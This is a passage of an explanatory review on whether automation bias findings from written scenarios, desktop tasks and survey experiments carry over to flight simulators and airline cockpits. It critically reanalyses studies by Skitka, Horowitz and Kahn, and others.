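# Do automation bias findings from scenario studies hold in full flight simulation and real operations?

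## Automation bias and the question of transfer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. Psychologists began to study it in aviation in the 1990s, and much of the evidence comes from students who read about a situation or did a simplified flying task on an ordinary computer. Airline crews work under very different conditions, so findings about students may not hold for them.

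A decision aid is a system that detects problems, diagnoses them or recommends actions to a person who decides. For example, as two pilots climb away from an airport, a cockpit computer might warn of a fire in the right engine and recommend shutting it down, although the engine's gauges look normal. Normal gauges do not rule out a fire, which can burn outside the core of the engine, but they are a reason to look further before giving up half the aircraft's thrust. If the warning is false and the pilots shut down a healthy engine because of it, they make a commission error, which means following a wrong message from the aid although other information contradicts it. If the engine really is failing and the gauges show it, but the computer displays nothing, pilots who miss the problem because they received no message make an omission error.

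Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A crew can be complacent for years without making either error, as long as the aid is right.

Neither an omission error nor a commission error proves automation bias on its own. People also overlook gauges in cockpits without computers, so researchers can attribute an omission to the aid only if they know how often people miss the same event without one. Skitka designed an experiment to make that comparison, described in *Automation*, a NASA-funded report of the late 1990s. Commission errors have no such baseline, because people can't follow a message unless the aid gives one. Following the computer is also sensible if it is right more often than the gauges, even when it turns out to be wrong. Skitka dealt with this by telling participants that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, a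 guarantee no pilot gets.

The concept of automation bias grew out of a collaboration between Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) gave an early definition, describing errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition includes the cause of the error, a heuristic or mental shortcut, but an experimenter who counts errors doesn't observe that cause. The research programme studied students and professional pilots in parallel from early on, and *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) still called the phenomenon "recently documented". The term is now used well beyond aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report*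 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who use AI tools.

### From the written page to the airliner

Researchers have looked for automation bias in settings that run from a sheet of paper to a scheduled flight.

In a scenario study, people read about a situation and say what they would do. They have to choose between two conflicting sources, but they don't have to notice the message, find the right gauge or look away from something else to read it. Skitka's scenarios also stated how often each source was right, for instance 80 per cent of the time for the gauges and 50 per cent for the computer. The aeroplane scenario was a written version of a simulated engine shutdown that *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) had used to study how crews make decisions.

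Unlike scenario studies, desktop simulations require participants to notice events for themselves. In the NASA program that Skitka used, participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Such a task strains their attention, and researchers can observe their errors instead of asking them to predict what they would do. But the simulated aircraft has hardly any systems to understand, the participants are usually not pilots, and their errors have little consequence for them.

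Part-task simulators reproduce some cockpit systems and duties. Pilots can use displays and procedures they know from work, so their training and habits affect how they respond. The simulators omit the rest of the flight, and often motion and the second pilot.

A full-flight simulator is a replica cockpit that a regulator has qualified for airline training. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Appendix F to Part 60* requires it to copy a specific type or model of aircraft, with an outside view and motion cues at least as good as those of a three-degree-of-freedom motion platform. These requirements cover the machine but not how a session is run, so an experimenter can start a session two minutes before a fire, with one pilot and no radio traffic.

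In full-mission simulation, a complete crew flies from start to finish, talks to air traffic control and carries out its normal duties, so the warning arrives in the middle of other work. The simulation still lacks real danger and the months of uneventful flying that normally come before an engine fire. Crews also know that simulator sessions tend to contain failures, which could make them more suspicious of a warning than they would be at work, or quicker to act on it.

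*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes two emergencies in ordinary airline service. In September 2007, an engine caught fire on an American Airlines MD-82 climbing out of St Louis. A starter valve had stuck open and its light had come on, but the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not turn to the checklist for it. Moments later the fire warning sounded, apparently to the first officer's surprise. Hydraulic and electrical problems followed, and the crew interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. In 2010, a Qantas crew worked through alerts for more than 90 minutes after an engine failure damaged much of the aircraft. The computer's instructions repeatedly sent them back to actions they had already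 taken. Eventually they set the lists aside and concentrated on what still worked.

Scenario texts do not contain interruptions like these. Line flying, however, lacks experimental control. Researchers cannot plant a false fire warning on a passenger flight or compare the crew with another that meets the same event without the aid, and they often cannot establish afterwards what the pilots looked at.

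Studies differ in their participants as well as their equipment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers AI decision aids outside aviation, separates studies by whether the participants were experts and whether the task resembled one from their own work. It raises the concern that paid online workers may rush to finish as many tasks as possible and so have little reason to check a recommendation. Medical students count as experts, but their expertise may not help much with an unfamiliar task, and the same applies to airline pilots tested on a joystick game.

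### What a simulator level certifies

Regulators assign training simulators a level based on how closely they match the aircraft. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) translates these levels into ratings on 14 features, including cockpit layout, handling, sound, motion and weather. A level D aeroplane simulator must match the specific aircraft on all 14, while level C allows a looser match on sound, vibration and the outside view. According to *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, a page by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), Europe will move from fixed levels to a "capability signature" that lists the rating for each feature from 30 April 2028.

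All of this concerns physical fidelity, or how closely the device resembles the aircraft. The US rules in eCFR's *Part 60* (2006) set exacting standards for it. A qualified pilot has to confirm that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft. Engineers can also disturb the controls and time how they swing back. In one accepted method, the time of the first swing has to be within 10 per cent of the aircraft's.

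Psychological fidelity is the degree to which a simulation draws out the same attention, expectations, workload and reasoning as the real task. None of the 14 European features describes the crew, how busy or surprised it is, or what it believes about its warning system. Psychological fidelity does not always match physical fidelity. A crude desktop task may reproduce the strain of dividing attention quite well, while a level D simulator may tell researchers little about ordinary checking if the pilots have guessed that the experiment is about false alarms. The use of a full-flight simulator is therefore not, by itself, a reason to believe that a result holds in line operations.

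### Four things that might transfer

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. Whether automation bias "transfers" to the cockpit is several separate questions.

One question about transfer is whether pilots make commission errors at all. Another is whether a variable moves the errors in the same direction in both settings. Mosier and colleagues faced a question of this kind with accountability. Having to answer for one's judgements was known to reduce many biases, but nobody had established how far this carried over to tasks that people perform, as opposed to judgements they give. A third question is how often the errors occur. A safety regulator would most like to know this, since an error in one warning out of two calls for a different response from an error in one out of two hundred.

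Students and pilots may follow false warnings at the same rate for different reasons. Students may do so because they are bored and never look at the gauges, and pilots because they are trained to treat every fire warning as real. A remedy that worked on the students, such as making the gauges more prominent, might then do nothing for the pilots.

People who validate simulators describe part of this problem in terms of absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it yields the same values as the real task. It has relative validity if differences between conditions come out the same way, even though the values are off. Suppose drivers take a bend at 100 km/h in a simulator and at 90 km/h on the road, and a warning sign slows them by 10 km/h in both. The simulator then has relative but not absolute validity for speed.

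Some researchers grant relative validity if an effect has the same direction in both settings, while others also require it to be of similar size. The second criterion is ambiguous, because size can be compared as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose that 60 per cent of students follow a false warning before a training course and 30 per cent do so after it, while for pilots the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. The course halves the errors in both groups, but it prevents 30 errors per hundred warnings among students and 10 among pilots. Neither kind of validity establishes what causes the effect.

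### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

The psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 paper, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, argues against dismissing laboratory work as artificial, because not every experiment needs to resemble the world. His best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could choose between a wire "mother" that gave milk and a cloth one that did not. A leading theory of the time held that attachment grows out of feeding, which predicted that the infants would cling to the wire mother. They clung to the cloth one, so the prediction failed, although the experiment was never meant to show how monkeys live in the wild. On Mook's view, the improved understanding carries over to the world, rather than the finding itself. An experiment can also show that something is possible, whether or not it is common.

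The defence fails when someone uses the result as a forecast. A percentage from a desktop task does not estimate how often crews shut down healthy engines, and Mook did not claim that such numbers generalise. The defence also fails if the simplified task leaves out the process the theory is about. For example, an experiment that gives people the gauge readings cannot show how often they would have looked for them.

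Skitka used scenario studies to separate two explanations of commission errors. People may fail to check the other information, or they may see it but give it too little weight. Skitka reasoned that if people still favoured the computer when both sources were in plain view, they must be discounting the gauges. The students showed no such overall preference, so Skitka concluded in favour of failure to check. An artificial setting is a fair way to test whether people inherently distrust gauges next to a computer. Extending the result to a busy pilot who does glance at the gauges requires the further assumption that the pilot will weigh them as evenly as the students did.

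### The question Skitka left open

The other purpose concerned action bias, a preference for the source that recommends doing something over the one that recommends doing nothing. In the engine fire case, the computer recommends shutting the engine down and the gauges imply leaving it alone, so an observer cannot tell whether a crew that shuts it down trusts the computer or wants to do something. Skitka recognised that the earlier desktop experiments had the same flaw, because the aid consistently called for action while the gauges generally implied no action or a different one.

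Two of the scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, were designed to separate a bias towards the computer from a bias towards action. For half the participants, the computer called for action and the gauges showed nothing wrong; for the other half, it was the reverse. People leaned towards whichever source called for action, at least under some conditions of risk. Skitka drew lessons from this for the design of real systems, but Mook's argument does not extend to those lessons. Skitka also asked future researchers to find out whether the action bias would replicate in "more externally valid contexts". The report names the desktop task, a NASA part-task simulator known as the mini-ACFS, and full flight simulation as such contexts.

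A replication in flight would have to do more than move the study from paper to a simulator. The aeroplane scenario could not reveal a preference for action, because both sources called for shutting down an engine and disagreed only about which one. The evidence for action bias came from students imagining themselves as drivers and reactor supervisors. If pilots share this bias, some of the commission errors that researchers have attributed to automation would have been just as likely if a gauge, rather than the computer, had raised the alarm.

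## Written scenario studies

Skitka ran three scenario studies with separate groups of students, who took part for course credit. Seventy students read about an aeroplane, 69 about a car and 61 about a nuclear power plant. The method came from research on everyday reasoning. In one story from that research, two women reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that her flight left on time, the other that hers was delayed and left three minutes ago. Many people expect the second woman to feel worse, although the consequence is the same for both. Skitka wanted an equally simple test of whether people who know exactly how reliable a computer and a set of gauges are still follow the computer when the gauges are more likely to be right.

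### How the scenarios worked

In the aeroplane scenario, the student is a pilot who hears a bang, smells smoke and finds the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off. The gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The aircraft has only two engines, so a pilot who turns off the wrong one might not reach an airport.

The students first had to show that they understood what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices about this one emergency. The computer and the gauges were each right 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. The choices covered every combination of these conditions (3 × 3 × 2 = 18). Skitka gives the highest reliability as 90 per cent when describing the choices, but as 99 per cent in the introduction and parts of the analysis. The calculations below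 use 90 per cent, which also appears in a sample question.

Each choice scored +1 if the person followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. An average of zero means people followed each source half the time, and an average of +0.36 means they followed the computer in 68 per cent of choices.

In one of the choices, the computer is right 50 per cent of the time, the gauges are right 80 per cent of the time, and the nearest airport is far away. If exactly one engine is damaged and there is no other evidence about which, the computer is no better than a coin toss. A pilot can therefore ignore its message, and the chance that engine 2 is damaged is 80 per cent. A student who turns off engine 2 scores −1, and one who turns off engine 1 scores +1.

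The calculation is less obvious when both sources carry information. Suppose the computer is right 90 per cent of the time and the gauges 80 per cent, and that they err independently. Only the computer is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases, and only the gauges are right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. If the two disagree, one of these must have happened, so the computer is right in 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. Following the computer is still correct, but the chance that it is right is well below 90 per cent.

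The car scenario put the student on a city highway late in the evening. For half the students, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem but the computer found nothing, even when the driver pressed a button to make it check again. The risk of stopping depended on the neighbourhood, which was either safe and familiar or known to be unsafe.

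In the nuclear scenario, the student is a shift supervisor who has to decide whether to shut down a reactor. Again, the computer raised the alarm for half the students and the gauges for the other half. A shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. This time the risk lay in doing nothing, and versions of the scenario differed in whether an overheating core could release harmful radioactivity. Skitka used only two levels of reliability, 90 and 80 per cent, because the effects of reliability had been stable in the other studies. The method section still mentions 18 choices, although this design has only eight combinations.

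### No overall preference for the computer

In all three studies, the average score was close to zero. The last column of the table is calculated from Skitka's averages and standard deviations, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Standard deviation | Choices that followed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 50.5% (46–55%) |
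| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 49.5% (43–56%) |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 52% (44–60%) |

The aeroplane result is fairly precise, so any preference is likely to be small. But the nuclear result is compatible with students following the computer in 60 per cent of choices, which would be a noticeable bias.

In the aeroplane study, students followed the computer more often when its stated reliability was higher, and the same was true of the gauges. When one source was more reliable than the other, the great majority followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The distance to the airport made no difference. When the two sources were equally reliable, students chose the computer slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

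Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this to mean that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. However, the two groups may have differed only in what they chose when the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, which would be a much weaker preference than the split suggests. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who followed the better source in the other 12 and picked the computer in all six would score 6/18, or +0.33. One who picked the gauges in all six would score −0.33.

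Skitka also looked for personality traits linked to following the computer. She found one weak correlation in each study, of about 0.26, each with a different trait: closed-mindedness, intolerance of ambiguity and a preference for order. With so many traits tested, these correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Action bias in the car and the reactor

The averages in the other two studies were near zero for a different reason. In the nuclear study, students followed the computer in 68 per cent of choices when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed, and followed the gauges in 69 per cent when the gauges did. These opposite tendencies cancel out in the overall average. The two percentages are almost equal, which suggests that it hardly mattered to the students whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges.

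The car study showed the same pattern. In eight of the nine pairings of computer and gauge reliability, students leaned towards whichever source implied that they should stop. The exception was the least reliable computer paired with the most reliable gauges, where students followed the gauges regardless of the reading. The preference for action was strongest when the two sources were equally reliable.

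Risk changed the strength of the preference. Drivers in the safe neighbourhood tended to stop even when the less reliable source indicated trouble, while those in the unsafe neighbourhood showed no preference. Reactor supervisors favoured a shutdown at both levels of risk, but much more strongly when radioactivity could escape. Skitka concluded that people are biased towards action when acting has little downside or when doing nothing could be disastrous, and described some of these choices as less rational "from a reliability point of view".

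A rational driver should consider the initial probability of a fault and the cost of a new engine as well as reliability. Suppose the computer is right 80 per cent of the time and warns of overheating, while gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time show nothing. If a fault and a healthy engine were equally likely at first, the chance of a fault is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent, and stopping on a safe street is worth it to avoid that risk of a ruined engine. If only one engine in twenty had a fault at first, the chance after the two readings would be about 2 per cent, and driving on would look more sensible. The scenario included neither the initial probability nor the cost of a new engine, so nobody can tell from the students' answers whether they were biased or merely careful.

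The wording also favoured action. When the gauges showed the fault, students read that the owner's manual called for turning off the car, or that their training called for shutting down the reactor. When the computer raised an alarm, they read its recommendation to do the same. No version contained a comparable instruction to carry on, only an indication that everything was normal. Some students may have acted because they were following an instruction rather than because they preferred to act.

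The remaining evidence suggests that people respond to the consequences of missing a real alarm and of acting on a false one. Pilots face such consequences too, since ignoring a real engine fire can be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But pilots may weigh the two errors differently from students, and they also have procedures that specify part of the response in advance.

### From a null result to failure to check

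Skitka took the averages near zero as evidence that people follow wrong messages because they don't look at other information (the failure-to-check account, or "short-circuited" analysis), not because they see it and give it too little weight (the discounting account). If so, commission errors, like omission errors, would stem from a lack of vigilance.

Skitka found this encouraging because designers can make other information more prominent or require people to consult a second source before they decide, and instructors can train people to check. Correcting a tendency to devalue gauges, by contrast, would be "very, very difficult if not impossible".

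Participants in the scenario studies had no opportunity to fail to check, so the studies provide no direct evidence that people fail to check. They support that explanation only by elimination, and that support depends on how well they ruled out discounting and on whether these are the only two explanations.

The students' answers ruled out a mistaken belief in computers, but under favourable conditions. A pilot who discounts the gauges acts as though they were less reliable than they are. The students could hardly make this mistake, because every question gave the correct percentages. They also saw the same emergency 18 times with only the percentages and the risk changed, which encouraged them to compare the numbers. Pilots in a cockpit don't see the reliability of the fire warning displayed next to that of the temperature gauge. They have to judge both from training and experience, and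 a mistaken belief in computers could affect that judgement.

Stated percentages don't always have such a strong effect. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that a better understanding of an AI system's accuracy did not necessarily lead people to rely on it more appropriately. Their participants used the system too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability at the task. The students in the scenarios had no ability of their own to overestimate, because they were choosing between two instruments, which is easier than choosing between an instrument and one's own judgement.

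Philosophers have since drawn a similar distinction. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define weak automation bias as following an automated cue without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias as knowing of that evidence and following the cue anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as unwarranted deference to a machine. On this view, the two explanations are not rivals because both forms occur, and the question is how often each does in a given setting.

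Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a finding that is hard to reconcile with the elimination argument. In earlier work by Skitka's group, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to comply with recommendations that contradicted the available information, even though that information was easy to reach. The relationship was weaker in later experiments, and Skitka's group suggested that this was because attention and effort matter more, and beliefs less, when information is harder to obtain. If so, discounting should be easiest to find when all the information is easy to see, as it was in the scenarios. Perhaps the stated percentages kept beliefs about computers from influencing people's responses. None of the studies described here tested this by running the same scenarios with and without the percentages.

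The other difficulty is that reading two sentences on a page takes almost no effort, whereas a pilot who checks a gauge has to take attention away from flying, find the right display and interpret it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, varied the effort required in five studies with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. They suggest that some experiments have found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not reduce the effort of checking enough.

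A null result from a study where checking takes no effort is weak evidence of how people behave when it does, although it makes a general, overriding preference for computers unlikely. A hurried pilot might glance at a normal reading and dismiss it, which would be discounting caused by workload. To tell failure to check from discounting, researchers would have to vary the effort of checking and record who checked. If failure to check causes the errors, they should become rare among people who have seen the contradicting information, whereas if discounting causes them, many of these people should still follow the computer.

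### Aircraft identification in nine countries

More recent survey experiments have dropped the stated percentages and given participants something to judge for themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw a picture of an aeroplane and used features such as wing shape to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to identify the aeroplane and some features were partly or fully hidden.

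After answering, participants usually received advice from a team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. They did not know that the advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret the result for the first group as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject sound automated advice, and the result for the second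 as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. They think the people with the most background were better at judging when to rely on AI.

However, people who switched may have been correcting a mistake, so the rate of switching is not a rate of error. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested source, so the curve alone can't separate biased participants from sensible ones. The results for people who had done poorly in practice are more informative. The share of their switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

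Like the students in the scenarios, these participants showed no general preference for machines. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

Participants studied the aircraft and committed to an answer before receiving any advice, so the experiment measures how people weigh advice against a judgement they have already made. It can't show whether advice stops them from looking in the first place. In a cockpit, the warning often comes first, and pilots then decide what else to look at. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* cites evidence that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Other things being equal, the aircraft identification task should therefore produce less automation bias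 than an alarm would.

### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that military personnel would have no reason to perform the task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

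Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of rounds (143 of 1,592), and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516). These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

The overall rates include rounds in which the AI was right, so they are not the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Both are about twice the overall rates, and the gap between the groups remains.

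Even these rates are probably too low. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but judging by the totals, they seem to have counted all easy rounds with AI advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 such rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. Only about half that many should involve a contradiction. When wrong advice agreed with a person's wrong first answer, the person could not switch to it, so including these rounds lowers the measured rate of automation bias.

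The same way of counting would explain an odd result about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds. Since the advice was correct in only around half of the rounds, people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore doubtful.

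The difference between cadets and the public looks more robust, but its cause is unclear. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and people who know the answer need advice less. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the public answered in 2022 while the cadets answered in 2025, when many more people had seen AI make mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers from a compulsory course. About 45 per cent of those invited took part, and they may have taken the task more seriously than members of a survey panel.

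Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Consistent with this explanation, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

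The comparison suggests that commission errors also occur in a group with relevant training, but at perhaps half the rate seen in the public, which is a reason not to apply the public's percentages to professionals. The cadets' rate cannot be assumed to hold for professionals either, since cadets are still students and do not identify aircraft for a living. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice.

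### Expertise, motivation and the length of the task

A wider comparison gives similar results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with medical knowledge on unfamiliar work, such as labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the count contains an error.) All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on their own kind of task.

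The online workers' lack of incentive may explain part of this pattern, but the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present and which nobody can check on the spot. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, report from two of their own studies that people often relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but much too heavily in difficult ones. Counting studies also gives small ones the same weight as large ones, and a small study of experts can easily miss a modest bias. The pattern is a reason to expect less automation bias among pilots than among online workers, but it doesn't show that expertise is the cause.

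The experiments themselves may also make people careless. Studies of AI advice often require 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, and participants may get tired of checking. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose an occupation for each from a list of five. An AI prediction appeared above each biography, and one in every five predictions was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

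Over-reliance generally grew as the tasks went on, and people spent less and less time on each. In the single-session group, agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47 per cent in the first block of five to 60 per cent in the tenth, based on the fitted trend. Splitting the work into short sessions didn't reduce over-reliance. One analysis found no reliable difference between the two designs, and another found more over-reliance in the short sessions. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the design meant to be less tiring may have been just as annoying. Zhang and colleagues left open whether long studies provoke over-reliance or people come to trust an AI too much over time regardless.

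Zhang and Reicherts later drew a firmer conclusion from the same experiment. They emphasise that over-reliance increased even with short, spread-out sessions, and take this as a sign that people find it hard to stay engaged when an AI gives them finished answers. With 47 participants in four conditions, the data can't strongly support this conclusion. Over-reliance also fell slightly in one of the conditions, short sessions without explanations.

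Small samples are a common problem in this field. Collins (2025), who has read hundreds of such papers, complains in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that few researchers register their hypotheses in advance and that fewer than 10 per cent of the papers came with openly available data. The nine-country survey had a large sample and preregistered hypotheses, which makes its results more trustworthy as findings about survey participants but no more applicable to a cockpit.

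If over-reliance grows with experience of an aid, long experiments may be more realistic than short ones in that respect, because pilots work with the same warning systems for years. Those systems are also right far more often than the aids in these experiments, which were wrong in a fifth of cases in Zhang and colleagues' study and in about half in Horowitz and Kahn's. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Written studies may therefore understate the problem because participants don't have time to come to trust the aids, though they may also overstate it by using participants with little skill or motivation.

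## Desktop simulations with students and trained volunteers

In desktop simulations, unlike in the written scenarios, people can fail to check information. Researchers can count how often people miss or ignore information that was on the screen all along.

### The W/PANES experiment

Skitka's desktop experiments ran on W/PANES, the NASA program with a joystick task, four gauges and a map. The joystick task never paused and took most of the students' attention. On the map, a square moved past red and blue triangles, and whenever it touched one, students pressed the button of the same colour to simulate radioing their position. When a gauge went into the red, students pressed its button, and when three gauges were in the red at once, they pressed a reset button. If students did not respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and they could no longer respond.

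Eighty students took part, half of them with an automated monitoring aid that announced events on the same screen and recommended what to do. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid was correct for 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students who had the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map could not.

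| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so the omissions must have come from working with the aid. Commission errors were even more common. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

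The NASA report is inconsistent about the omission errors. Its discussion gives aided students an accuracy of 65 per cent on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is an accuracy of 59 per cent. The other averages confirm the lower figure. Aided students responded correctly to 83.03 ordinary events and 3.56 unannounced ones, and they resisted 2.08 wrong instructions. These add up to 88.67, exactly the overall score in the report, whereas an accuracy of 65 per cent would give 89.01. The 65 per cent is probably the rate of commission errors, since students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the figures that way, with errors on 65 per cent of the false prompts and misses on 41 per cent of the unannounced events.

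Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses than students without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) emphasise in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the journal version of the experiment, that unaided students did better on a monitoring task, which is true of the unannounced events. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost them about six on the faulty ones. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful once roughly one event in five was faulty. This calculation gives all errors equal weight, although missing an engine fire is much more serious than missing a triangle on a map.

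The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it cannot explain why they followed it. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Those who felt the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both types, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66.

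In Skitka's report, the more often people thought the aid had failed, the fewer errors they made (correlations between −0.28 and −0.44). Yet Skitka describes the opposite, a paradox in which the people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlations are what one would expect, but they don't necessarily mean that distrust protected people. Those who checked the gauges would have caught the aid failing more often, so their checking could explain both their low opinion of it and their good results.

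### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. But people tend to put less effort into a shared task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

To find out which tendency was stronger, Skitka recruited 144 students to work on W/PANES, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

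The crews also received different training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must. A third group learned that they must check and also heard about omission and commission errors and people's tendency to over-rely on such aids.

Neither the second person nor the prompt significantly affected either type of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Only the training that named the errors had a clear effect. Crews with that training followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews who learned that they could check and 3.31 for crews who learned that they must check. The training did not significantly change the number of missed events (omission errors).

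A 1998 conference abstract reports that training reduced omission errors too. The NASA report contradicts this, as does Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 journal article on the experiment, which states that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. These two accounts are later and fuller, so they deserve more weight than the abstract. Their result also makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember their training, while an unannounced event gives them no cue, so they have to keep scanning the gauges for the whole session to catch it.

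Even the best-trained crews followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from students realising what the experiment was about, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted beyond the session.

The null result for pairs does not rule out a benefit from a second crew member. Crews varied so much that a real reduction of 0.7 omission errors per crew, more than a third of the average, would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The student co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and had no established way of challenging the person at the controls, whereas airline crews train to cross-check each other. A companion experiment with pilots had no solo pilots for comparison, so it could not show whether a second pilot reduces errors.

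### Steady and changing reliability

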